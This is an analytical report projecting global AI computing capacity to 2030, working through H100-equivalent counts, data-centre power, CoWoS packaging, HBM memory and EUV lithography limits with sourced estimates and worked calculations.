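# Projections of the world's AI computing capacity through 2030

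## What is being projected, and where does the total stand now?

Projections of AI computing capacity are forecasts of how much specialised AI hardware will exist worldwide at a future date, usually 2030, and which companies and countries will hold it. This hardware consists of AI accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models require. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) are the most common kind. Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) and Amazon's Trainium are custom accelerators, which a large buyer designs or commissions for its own use. Developers need accelerators both to train models and to run them for users (inference), so the number of accelerators limits how much of either the world can do.

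Published totals for 2030 differ widely, partly because forecasters disagree about the future and partly because one counts chips sold while another measures the electricity that data centres in operation will draw.

### Stock, additions and the H100-equivalent

The installed stock is the sum of all AI accelerators in existence at a given date, weighted by their speed or their power draw, less those that owners have retired. Annual additions are the capacity that manufacturers deliver in one year. An identity links the two:

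stock at the end of next year = stock at the end of this year − retirements + additions

Adding chips together requires a common unit, because a new chip may do eight times the work of one from 2020. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The main public count in this unit is *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch divides each chip's specified peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. A TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e.

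"8-bit" means that the chip stores each number in a calculation using eight binary digits. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. Epoch chose 8 bits because the major AI laboratories now use that format widely for training as well as inference. The choice often makes little difference, since halving the length of the numbers usually doubles every chip's speed. It matters when one chip supports a format that another lacks. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the H100's successor, has circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, and the H100 does not. A Blackwell B200 therefore counts as two and a half H100s at 8 bits, but as about five if the forecaster uses its 4-bit speed. An H100e total with no stated format can be off by a factor of two.

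Even with the number format fixed, H100e measures theoretical speed. Inference also depends on memory and on communication between chips, as Jason Li (2026) argues in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li used an index that includes both and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. A forecast in H100e may therefore understate how much more work the hardware of 2030 will do.

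### Chip power and facility power

Forecasters who start from electricity measure capacity in gigawatts (GW) of either chip power or facility power. Chip power is the rated draw of the accelerators alone. Facility power is what the whole data centre needs, including servers, networking and cooling, and Epoch AI puts it at roughly twice chip power. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published when Epoch launched its database in January 2026, put the combined draw of the chips Epoch had counted at over 10 GW, about twice the average consumption of New York City. Data centres for all of those chips would have needed something like 20 GW.

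The number of H100e per gigawatt changes with every chip generation. The ratios below come from dividing the columns of the dataset behind Epoch AI's *AI chip production*.

| Accelerator | H100e per chip (8-bit) | Chip power (watts) | Million H100e per GW of chip power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 400 | 0.8 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 | 700 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 | 1,200 | 2.1 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.8 |
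| Google TPUv7 | 2.3 | 960 | 2.4 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | 500 | 1.3 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 700 | 1.1 |

Halving the last column gives the figure per gigawatt of facility power. OpenAI's disclosed data-centre capacity of 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 provides a check. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts that capacity to about 1.7 million H100e, or 0.9 million per gigawatt of facility power. This is between the 0.7 million for the H100 and the 1.05 million for the B200, as one would expect of a fleet that mixed the two generations.

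### From wafer to working data centre

An accelerator begins as a logic wafer, a silicon disc from which the manufacturer cuts processor dies. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes most of the wafers for current accelerators. It prints their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Separate factories produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS process, then joins the dies and the HBM into one accelerator. Accelerator designs use these inputs in different proportions, so Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks logic, memory and packaging separately.

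The finished accelerator goes into a server. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are most commonly installed in a rack called the NVL72, which wires 72 of them together. Nvidia assembles only some of its servers, and firms such as Dell and Supermicro build many of the rest. Google designs the outline of its TPU, and the chip company Broadcom completes the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. A data-centre owner then installs the servers, connects them and supplies power and cooling. A shortage at any step holds back the running total, but a shortage of HBM does so by preventing chips from being made, while a shortage of electricity leaves finished chips in storage.

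Each step between sale and operation also takes time. Epoch estimates that manufacturers and designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If chips start work one quarter after sale, about 16 million H100e were operating at that date, and if they take two quarters, about 12 million were. There is little evidence on which delay to use. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months between delivery and first revenue, and by late 2025 it spoke of weeks. But Nvidia can book a sale when a server maker takes the chip, well before any cloud company receives it, so CoreWeave's figures cover only the last part of the delay.

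The gap is wide because sales are growing fast. When a stock triples every year, the stock three months ago was only three-quarters of today's. If sales levelled off, the gap would shrink to a small percentage even if companies installed servers no faster.

### How good is the count?

Companies seldom publish how many accelerators they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. For Nvidia, it takes quarterly revenue from AI computing products, splits it among chip models using the company's remarks to investors, and divides by an estimated average price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given figures that allow one check of the method. He said that by October 2025 the company's shipments outside China had reached 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and its close relatives) and 3 million Blackwells. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The agreement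 is good for an estimate of this kind, but the 15 per cent shortfall is in Blackwell, the newer and faster generation, so the error is more significant in H100 equivalents than in number of chips.

Epoch estimates the number of TPUs by dividing what it thinks Google pays Broadcom by a price per chip, which it estimates from the cost of parts. It is least sure of its estimate for Amazon's Trainium. Most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals for particular chips extend by a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central figure. Independent errors will partly cancel in the world total, but an error in Nvidia's prices would not, because Nvidia supplies more than half of that total.

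Epoch does not subtract retired chips from its total. It thinks a chip's working life is probably three to six years and that retirements have little effect on the total, and its own data support this for now. The accelerators it counts for 2022 and 2023 come to about 1.6 million H100e, so scrapping all of them would lower the total at the end of 2025 by only 8 per cent. Ignoring retirements is riskier in a projection. Chips delivered in 2025 will be at least five years old at the end of 2030, and if additions have stopped growing by then, retirements will offset much of what is added.

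Some sources give lower totals for roughly the same date. Epoch's launch announcement in January 2026 gave "more than 15 million" H100e, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 17.1 million. Epoch's January figures for Nvidia and Google covered the last quarter of 2025 only up to around the start of November. The Stanford report repeats the growth rate that Epoch was publishing early in the year, which suggests that it used the same data rather than making a separate estimate.

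### The stock and its growth

Epoch estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 and that additions that year were 2.7 times those of 2024. A stock of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 therefore implies about 6.7 million a year earlier and additions of about 13.3 million during 2025. Additions in 2024 were then about 4.9 million, which leaves 1.8 million at the end of 2023. This is close to the 1.6 million obtained by adding up Epoch's entries chip by chip.

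In early 2026 Epoch used a single trend line from 2022 onwards to estimate that quarterly sales were growing 3.3 times a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. A later analysis, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026), divides the period and finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for the new H100. The older rate averages that surge with the slower growth since, so extending it to 2030 in effect assumes that similar surges will keep raising the average.

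It is unclear whether growth has slowed further within the period since 2024. Epoch AI reports some evidence that it has, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Epoch AI also notes that the data may reflect a transition between Nvidia's chip generations, because the company has begun to ship its new Rubin chips but had recorded no Rubin revenue by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. Meanwhile, Google's supply has jumped. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in one quarter of 2026 to 2 million H100e, which is more than the whole world had at the end of 2023.

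The figure of 20 million is now almost a year old. If additions in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, manufacturers will deliver about 33 million H100e this year, bringing the total sold to about 53 million by the end of the year. In May, Epoch made a rougher estimate that capacity would grow two- to threefold during 2026, which implies a total of 40 to 60 million.

A forecast to 2030 depends much more on how fast additions grow than on whether the 2025 stock was 12 million or 20 million H100e. When additions grow 2.5-fold a year, each year's additions exceed all earlier ones combined. If that rate continues from 2025 to 2030 and no chips are retired, the total reaches about 2.2 billion H100e, compared with about 850 million if additions double each year.

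### Where a forecast can start

Neither of those two calculations is a credible forecast, because neither accounts for whether anyone could build or power that much computing capacity. Even with chips as efficient as the TPUv7, 2.2 billion H100e would need about 1,800 GW of facility power, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that all AI computing drew tens of gigawatts in mid-2026. Forecasters therefore look for a firmer basis than the trend.

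A supply-based projection starts from what the chip industry can make, such as wafers, HBM and packaging, and estimates how many accelerators that could yield. Factories take years to build, so much of the supply for the near future is already visible. But manufacturing capacity sets only an upper limit, since buyers may want less.

Other projections start from capital expenditure (capex), the money that companies spend on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, servers, buildings and power equipment. The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, the biggest owners of cloud data centres: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. Epoch uses this method for its 2026 expectation. Hyperscaler capex has been growing by about 70 per cent a year, and chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so the capacity bought each year should be about 2.2 times the previous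 year's. In 2025 capex grew at a similar rate, but the capacity added was 2.7 times that added in 2024, so capex growth is only a rough guide. Companies may have spent a larger share of capex on chips, or other buyers may have expanded faster than the hyperscalers.

A third group counts data centres under construction. In *Datacenters 2027*, written for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) expect about 50 GW of new capacity in 2027 alone. If all of it held accelerators, that capacity would house about 50 million H100e at the B200's ratio. Growth of 2.5 times a year would deliver 83 million H100e in 2027. Both figures can be right only if the chips of 2027 do much more computing per watt than the B200, or if many are delivered before there is a data centre to house them.

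Demand-based projections start from expected use, spending or electricity consumption. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, for example, starts from use. It bases its calculation on serving one openly available model, Kimi K2.6, and concludes that a shortage is near on present trends, especially for AI agents that handle long documents and histories. But the amount of hardware needed for each answer keeps falling, and the same analysis predicts that small, cheap models will soon match today's best. Even a correct forecast of use in 2030 would therefore not determine how many chips are needed.

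## How many AI chips can packaging and memory makers supply through 2028?

A supply-based projection for the next two years depends mainly on CoWoS packaging and HBM, because accelerators already take nearly all of the world's output of both. Accelerators use only a small part of the world's advanced logic wafers, so their designers can get more wafers by taking production away from phones and PCs. But more packaging and HBM have to come from new or converted production lines.

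### Who uses the packaging, memory and logic

The main evidence is a study in which Epoch AI estimated how much of each input went to the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) in 2025. It began with its own estimates of chip sales and worked back to the date when factories had used the inputs, about 16 weeks before shipment for logic dies and 8 weeks for packaging and memory. It added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold, then converted chips into inputs:

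CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

A CoWoS wafer, unlike a logic wafer, is a disc of interposers, the wired bases on which TSMC mounts processor dies and memory stacks. Packaging yield is the share of finished packages that work. The memory formula includes it because the memory in a failed package is lost.

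Few of these quantities are public, so Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation. In each of 10,000 runs, it drew a value for every uncertain quantity from a plausible range and recalculated the shares. In the median result, the four designers used over 90 per cent of CoWoS capacity and of HBM by value, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic output. The methodology for Epoch's quarterly data, which uses a 10-week lag for logic and treats inventories differently, gives 87 per cent for CoWoS, 90 per cent for HBM and 10 per cent for logic. The gap between logic and the other two inputs is far too large for such choices to close.

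A high share does not prove a shortage, however. Manufacturers make HBM and CoWoS packages largely for accelerators, so the shares would be high even in a glut. Epoch also infers HBM supply from sales, so its figures would leave out idle memory production lines.

Memory seems to have replaced packaging as the tighter limit on AI chip supply during 2025. The four designers used 98 to 99 per cent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and the first of 2025, but 83 to 86 per cent for the rest of 2025, after TSMC had expanded. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds during 2024 to 97 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, by which time SK Hynix and Micron had sold their year's output. US export controls account for part of that rise, since they cut off Chinese buyers.

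### How much packaging capacity is coming

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. The figures below come from analysts, investors and equipment suppliers, and those from 2026 onwards are forecasts.

| End of year | TSMC's CoWoS capacity (wafers a month) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 115,000–140,000 |
| 2027 | 170,000–260,000 |
| 2028 | 260,000 |

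Forecasts of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity at the end of 2026 have risen repeatedly. In mid-2025 the Taiwanese technology news service DIGITIMES projected 88,000 wafers a month because it expected growth in Nvidia's high-end shipments to slow. By March 2026 the target was 125,000, according to the IDC analysis *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026). In July the brokerage Mizuho raised its forecast from 120,000 to 140,000 (TechNews, *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能*, 2026). Equipment makers that month put the figure above 130,000, compared with an original plan of 110,000, according to the Chinese financial news site 东方财富網 (*消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片*, 2026).

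Forecasts for 2027 are further apart. In March 2026 the brokerage KGI raised its forecast from 155,000 to 170,000 wafers a month in *Further upside for CoWoS capacity expansion* (2026), which named land, trained staff and cleanrooms as the constraints. Four months later, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) relayed market talk that equipment makers regard 200,000 as a low target and optimists expect 240,000 to 260,000.

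In May, TSMC forecast that its CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80 per cent a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). Growth of 80 per cent a year for five years would multiply capacity by 19. A total of 200,000 in 2027 would then imply about 10,600 in 2022, which is plausible given the 13,000 to 16,000 in 2023. The forecast therefore supports the middle of the range but doesn't rule out either end.

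There is little evidence about packaging capacity in 2028, which depends largely on decisions TSMC has yet to make. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a newsletter's summary of a Taiwanese news report, projects 260,000 wafers a month by 2028, double the 130,000 it expects at the end of 2026. Optimists expect capacity to reach 260,000 by 2027. Packaging tools take seven to nine months from order to delivery, so TSMC can still change its 2027 capacity with orders placed in early 2027, if it has buildings for the tools.

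Investors cited by TrendForce, a market research firm, expected packaging companies other than TSMC to add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of capacity, bringing the industry close to 200,000 in 2026. Much of this capacity will not be used for accelerators. TSMC gives AI accelerators priority on its own lines, so makers of server CPUs (general-purpose processors) are turning to ASE, SPIL and Amkor, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026). CPUs are also competing for capacity at TSMC. Morgan Stanley expects them to raise AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027 and reduce Nvidia's share, according to Yang's *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (2026).

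Intel offers a different process, EMIB, which embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate (the board beneath the chips) instead of using a full-size interposer as CoWoS does. Its capacity therefore cannot be stated in CoWoS wafers. Intel aims for high-volume production of the latest version, EMIB-T, to support customers in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026). Some orders may already have moved from TSMC to Intel. TrendForce's *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026) describes HBM shipments worth about $1.3 billion to Malaysia, where Intel is thought to be the only company able to package HBM at scale. This evidence is circumstantial and does not show how many accelerators Intel can complete.

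The shortage of CoWoS packaging seems to be easing, but it may not be over. Investors expected the shortfall to shrink from about 20 per cent of demand in June to 10 per cent by the end of 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) reports that Jun He, the TSMC vice-president in charge of packaging, said in August that supply was "very close" to demand. But in October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed an unconfirmed report of a price rise that a supplier with spare capacity would be unlikely to consider, and DIGITIMES still described the lines as full in November.

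### From wafers to accelerators

A worked example for 2026 converts a packaging forecast into a forecast of annual additions, assuming that every accelerator is an Nvidia B200.

Chips sold in 2026 go through packaging about eight weeks before sale, so they use capacity from roughly November 2025 to October 2026. If TSMC's capacity rises steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month during 2026, it averages about 90,000 a month over that period, or 1.08 million wafers in total.

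The number of packages per wafer depends on their size. Epoch AI estimates it by laying out the processor dies and the 11-by-11-millimetre memory stacks, then counting how many copies of that layout fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. A B200 has two processor dies, each close to one reticle, the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure (about 26 by 33 millimetres). With four memory stacks down each side, the layout measures about 55 by 52 millimetres, and 16 copies fit on a wafer in a regular grid.

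Epoch puts the yield of the older CoWoS process at 95 to 99 per cent and that of the Blackwell version a little lower. At 95 per cent, and with 2.5 H100e in each B200 at 8-bit precision, the calculation is:

1.08 million wafers × 16 packages × 0.95 × 2.5 H100e = 41 million H100e

If accelerators receive 87 per cent of TSMC's packaging capacity, as they did in 2025, that is enough for about 36 million H100e, or 33 for every wafer of total capacity. Simply continuing 2.5-fold growth gave 33 million for 2026, so TSMC's packaging lines could in principle support that growth.

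In 2025 the industry sold about 22 H100e per CoWoS wafer, while a fleet made up entirely of B200s would achieve 33. Epoch AI estimates that 580,000 to 625,000 wafers were available for that year's chips, and world sales came to about 13.3 million H100e. Many of the chips sold were slower than a B200, such as Amazon's Trainium2 and Nvidia's older Hopper generation. Other chips had used up packaging without reaching a customer. Nvidia ended the year with about 700,000 H200s in stock, and export controls had earlier stranded 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, a version made for China. A ratio of 22 is therefore a cautious assumption for later years.

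The next table applies both ratios to TSMC's packaging capacity, assuming 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, 200,000 at the end of 2027 and 260,000 at the end of 2028. It leaves out other packaging companies.

| Year of sale | CoWoS wafers (million) | Million H100e at 22 per wafer | Million H100e at 33 per wafer | Million H100e if additions grow 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.08 | 24 | 36 | 33 |
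| 2027 | 1.84 | 40 | 61 | 83 |
| 2028 | 2.64 | 58 | 87 | 208 |

On these assumptions, packaging falls behind the trend in 2027 and far behind it in 2028. Optimists forecast capacity of 260,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, but most of the extra capacity would arrive late in the year, so the higher 2027 figure would rise only from 61 million to about 69 million H100e, still below the trend. Keeping up with the trend in 2028 would require about 79 H100e per wafer, more than twice as many as in the B200 case. Faster chips will raise the number of H100e per wafer, but the last change of generation raised it by much less than that.

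The H100 has one processor die and is small enough for about 30 packages to fit on a wafer, which gives 29 H100e at 97 per cent yield. Only 16 B200 packages fit on a wafer, but they provide 38 H100e, about a third more computing capacity. Forecasts that count chips can therefore diverge sharply from forecasts that count H100e.

Packages are still growing. TSMC now makes 5.5-reticle packages in volume, with yields above 98 per cent, according to TrendForce. By the same geometry, only eight or nine fit on a wafer, so each must perform like about 4.5 H100s for the wafer to match one filled with B200s. TSMC plans a 14-reticle package for 2028, with around 10 large processor dies and 20 memory stacks. Because large rectangles waste much of a round wafer, only two or three would fit, carrying 20 to 30 processor dies in total, compared with 32 on a wafer of B200s.

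TSMC is developing CoPoS, a packaging process that replaces the wafer with a rectangular panel. TrendForce expects pilot production in mid-2027 and full-scale production between 2028 and 2029. If CoPoS succeeds, CoWoS wafers will no longer account for all of TSMC's packaging capacity by the end of the decade, though CoPoS can add little to the number of chips sold in 2028.

### How much memory those packages need

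The same calculation works for HBM, although the estimate is rougher because Epoch AI measures supply in dollars. It uses figures of $18 billion for the world market in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. At $15 a gigabyte, the top of the range Epoch applies to an older generation of HBM, $35 billion buys about 2.3 billion gigabytes. The four large designers' 90 per cent share comes to 2.1 billion gigabytes.

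A B200 carries 192 gigabytes of HBM. After losses in packaging, 2.1 billion gigabytes would be enough for about 10.4 million B200s, or 26 million H100e. The B300 has the same 8-bit speed but carries 288 gigabytes, so the same supply would make only 6.9 million chips, or 17 million H100e. Adding memory makes a chip better at serving large models, but when HBM is scarce, it also reduces the total computing capacity the industry can build, measured in H100e. A higher price per gigabyte would lower both estimates.

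If accelerators took 87 per cent of the packaging lines in the table and all of them were B300s, memory makers would have to supply about 4.3 billion gigabytes for 2026 and 10.6 billion for 2028. Supplying the 2028 amount would take about four and a half times their estimated 2025 output, or growth of about 66 per cent a year. If output grew by 50 per cent a year instead, there would be enough memory for about 65 million H100e in 2028, compared with the 87 million that packaging would allow.

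HBM production is hard to expand because HBM needs much more silicon than ordinary memory for the same number of bits. Micron has put the ratio at about three to one against DDR5, the standard memory of servers and PCs, so a memory maker that converts a line to HBM gives up about three gigabytes of ordinary memory for each gigabyte of HBM it gains. The vertical connections between the stacked dies and the wide interface to the processor take up area that an ordinary chip would use for storage. Stacking also lowers the share of usable output, because one bad layer ruins the stack. If each of 12 layers has a 99 per cent chance of being sound, only 89 per cent of stacks work.

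Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all HBM. In June 2026 DIGITIMES reported that SK Hynix was pushing to open its new factory at Yongin, South Korea, in 2027. Samsung has committed 70 per cent of its memory capacity until 2031, according to a September report by AsiaAI.FYI. Such long commitments make it less risky to build factories, but they do not make the factories start production sooner. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the HBM shortage to last through at least the end of 2027. If it is right, the shortage may keep additions in 2027 below the 61 million H100e in the packaging table, even if TSMC meets its targets.

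### Substrates

Finished packages also need substrates, whose insulating layers use Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF). In August, Wang (2026) reported in *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* that Nvidia, AMD and the hyperscalers have been reserving ABF substrate capacity through 2028. That same month, TSMC's Jun He named substrates and memory as bottlenecks for the next few years. Larger packages add to the pressure on supply because each one needs a larger substrate.

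Intel's EMIB does little to relieve this shortage, because it moves some of the difficult manufacturing from the interposer into the substrate. Package yields for EMIB-T are approaching 90 per cent, according to reports collected by TrendForce, but the substrate maker Unimicron is still working towards an initial substrate yield of around 50 per cent. Capacity reserved through 2028 does give suppliers a reason to expand, and their customers are now pressing them to plan for 2029 and 2030.

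## What ceiling do chip factories and lithography machines set for 2030?

Packaging companies can add a production line in less than a year if they already have the building, so today's packaging shortage is weak evidence about supply in 2030. Chip factories take two to three years to build and depend on ASML's EUV machines. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel argued that these machines will become the tightest limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029. He calculated that they could support at most about 200 GW of new AI capacity a year in 2030. Enverus, an energy-data firm, expects 25 GW. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about AI's share of the machines, and some probably comes from two meanings of "gigawatt".

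### Why the limit may move to factories

AI companies have so far obtained many of their logic wafers by displacing phone and PC chips. Patel thinks there is little left to displace, since Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix. This view seems to conflict with Epoch AI's estimate that the four largest accelerator designers used only 10 to 12 per cent of advanced logic output in 2025.

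Both can be right if the shortage is in the newest production lines. Chipmakers label each generation of their process in nanometres (nm), and Nvidia's Rubin accelerators need 3 nm lines. Those lines brought in 33 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and older 5 nm and 7 nm lines another 38 per cent, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026). SemiAnalysis figures cited in the interview give Nvidia about 70 per cent of 3 nm capacity by 2027. Apple used most of that capacity in 2025 and is now moving to 2 nm, which can free up 3 nm lines only once.

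More wafers require more factories, and TSMC is spending heavily on them. techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reported an initial 2026 capital budget of $52–56 billion. In July the company raised the midpoint by $8 billion to $62 billion, according to Morningstar. In October it kept the budget unchanged but raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44 per cent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Analysts quoted alongside TSMC's October earnings call expect $75–90 billion in 2027. The interviewer put TSMC's spending over the previous three years at about $100 billion.

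The unchanged budget does not seem to reflect weaker demand. TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large. He could not say whether it would widen or narrow, because customers were raising their requests while TSMC expanded. A supplier has reasons to overstate demand, but TSMC is also committing its own money to the expansion.

Little of this spending will produce chips before 2028. TSMC's second Arizona factory should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and an additional 3 nm factory in Tainan should follow in the first half of 2028. TSMC also expects to double its 2 nm output in 2027. Over the next few years it plans 13 factories in Taiwan and five or six abroad, though the Taiwanese total includes packaging plants. A factory takes two to three years to build, so one begun after early 2028 would add little to the accelerators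 sold in 2030. *89 fabs by 2030, 50 more by 2035* (Han, 2026) reports that the industry body SEMI counts nearly 89 factories planned or under construction for 2026–2030, but that count does not show how many will make leading-edge chips.

### Patel's calculation

Patel estimates that filling one gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Rubin systems takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of memory. Factories build up each wafer in layers, printing a pattern for each layer and then depositing and etching material. A 3 nm wafer has about 70 printed layers, about 20 of which need EUV light. Exposing a whole wafer for one of these EUV layers is called an EUV pass.

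| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EUV passes on 3 nm wafers, per GW | 55,000 × 20 | 1.1 million |
| All EUV passes, per GW | adding 5 nm and memory wafers | about 2 million |
| Passes per machine in a year | 75 an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% | about 590,000 |
| Machines needed per GW a year | 2 million ÷ 590,000 | 3.4, which Patel rounds to 3.5 |
| Machines in 2030 | 250–300 now, plus about 430 new ones | about 700 |
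| Ceiling if every machine served AI | 700 ÷ 3.5 | 200 GW a year |

Memory accounts for much of the total number of passes. Even if each 5 nm wafer needed 20 passes, the memory wafers would take about 780,000, or between four and five per wafer.

This limit applies to the capacity added each year, not to the installed total, and Patel does not expect AI to get every machine. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, adding 200 GW in a year would take about 920,000 3 nm wafers a month. The interviewer used 150,000 a month as a round figure for 3 nm production, and Patel noted that no company makes a million wafers a month on any one process. A shortage of factories would therefore keep annual additions well below 200 GW, however many EUV machines were available.

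### How many machines will there be?

Patel assumed that ASML would make about 70 EUV machines in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. ASML now plans to expand faster. In April, ASML (2026) expected to make at least 60 of its standard (low-NA) machines in 2026, and by July it expected about 65. It also planned to add 30 per cent more capacity in 2027 and was studying a further 30 per cent for 2028. Those increases would allow about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, two years ahead of Patel's schedule. JPMorgan analysts who met ASML's finance chief said the company was looking for ways to exceed 110 in 2028, according to Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates*.

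In ASML's *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Christophe Fouquet said that two 30 per cent increases in capacity would not meet demand and that the company was seeking more for 2028 and beyond. Some customers already want to order for 2029 and 2030. ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

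Faster deliveries raise the 2030 ceiling only slightly, because most of the lithography machines in use that year will be several years old. If ASML makes 110 machines a year from 2028 to 2030, the world will have 730 to 780 at the end of 2030, about 8 per cent more than Patel's 700. If output instead rises to 130 in 2029 and 150 in 2030, the total will be 790 to 840.

Many of the last machines would also arrive too late to make chips sold in 2030. ASML assembles each one in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes many months. Accelerators then ship about 16 weeks after their logic dies leave the factory. The number of machines at the end of 2029 is therefore a better basis for the estimate. On Patel's delivery schedule that number is about 600, which lowers the ceiling from 200 to about 170 GW.

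ASML's suppliers may be harder to expand than its own plant. Hsiao (2026) reported in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* that the company could manage both 30 per cent increases without new cleanrooms. But each machine needs about 18 extremely precise mirrors, most of them from the German optics company Zeiss, where Patel thinks fewer than a thousand people do this work. The machine's light source hits each falling droplet of tin with a laser three times to make it emit EUV light. Few people can build these parts, and training more takes years.

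Suppliers also remember earlier slumps. In 2022 the concern was that ASML was overestimating demand. Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *Lithography Intensity And Long-Term Wafer Demand*, called its long-term wafer model "highly questionable", partly because ASML itself classed a fifth of the wafer capacity to be added between 2025 and 2030 as inefficient. Long-term orders from chipmakers reduce the risk of expanding, but a supplier that waits for them before training staff may be able to add little output by 2029.

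### How much AI capacity does each machine support?

The assumption of 75 passes an hour is much more uncertain than the number of machines. ASML rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour and will introduce one rated at 260 in 2027, initially in small quantities. Patel left out improvements in throughput "for simplicity's sake". Some of the gap between 75 and 230 is expected, because older machines are slower and demanding layers often need more light than the standard dose the ratings assume. But Patel doesn't explain where the 75 comes from, and the ceiling rises in proportion to it. At 100 passes an hour, 700 machines could support about 270 GW.

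Chipmakers can also speed up the machines they already own. ASML now expects its revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines to grow by about 50 per cent in 2026, up from the 30 per cent or more it expected in July. Upgrades add capacity sooner than new machines because the factory already exists.

Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt may also be too high. About 60 dies of the largest printable size fit on a wafer, enough for 30 accelerators with two dies each. If a third of the dies fail, 55,000 wafers still yield 1.1 million accelerators. At the B300's 1,400 watts each, the accelerators alone would draw about 1.5 GW and need 3 GW of facility power. Rubin systems also contain CPUs and network chips made at 3 nm, which explain some of the difference. Patel does not break the figure down, so it is unclear whether these chips explain all of it.

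Data for 2025 provide a check on Patel's figure of 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt without assuming a machine speed or a number of wafers per gigawatt. *The Binding Constraint* (Haubert 2026), Enverus's summary of its June report, puts AI's share of EUV passes in 2025 at 20 to 25 per cent. If about 250 machines were in use, that share is equivalent to 50 to 63 machines working only for AI. The 13.3 million H100e added that year need between 13 and 19 GW of facility power, depending on the mix of H100s and B200s. Dividing machines by power gives between 2.6 and 5 machines per gigawatt, and Patel's figure is near the middle of that range.

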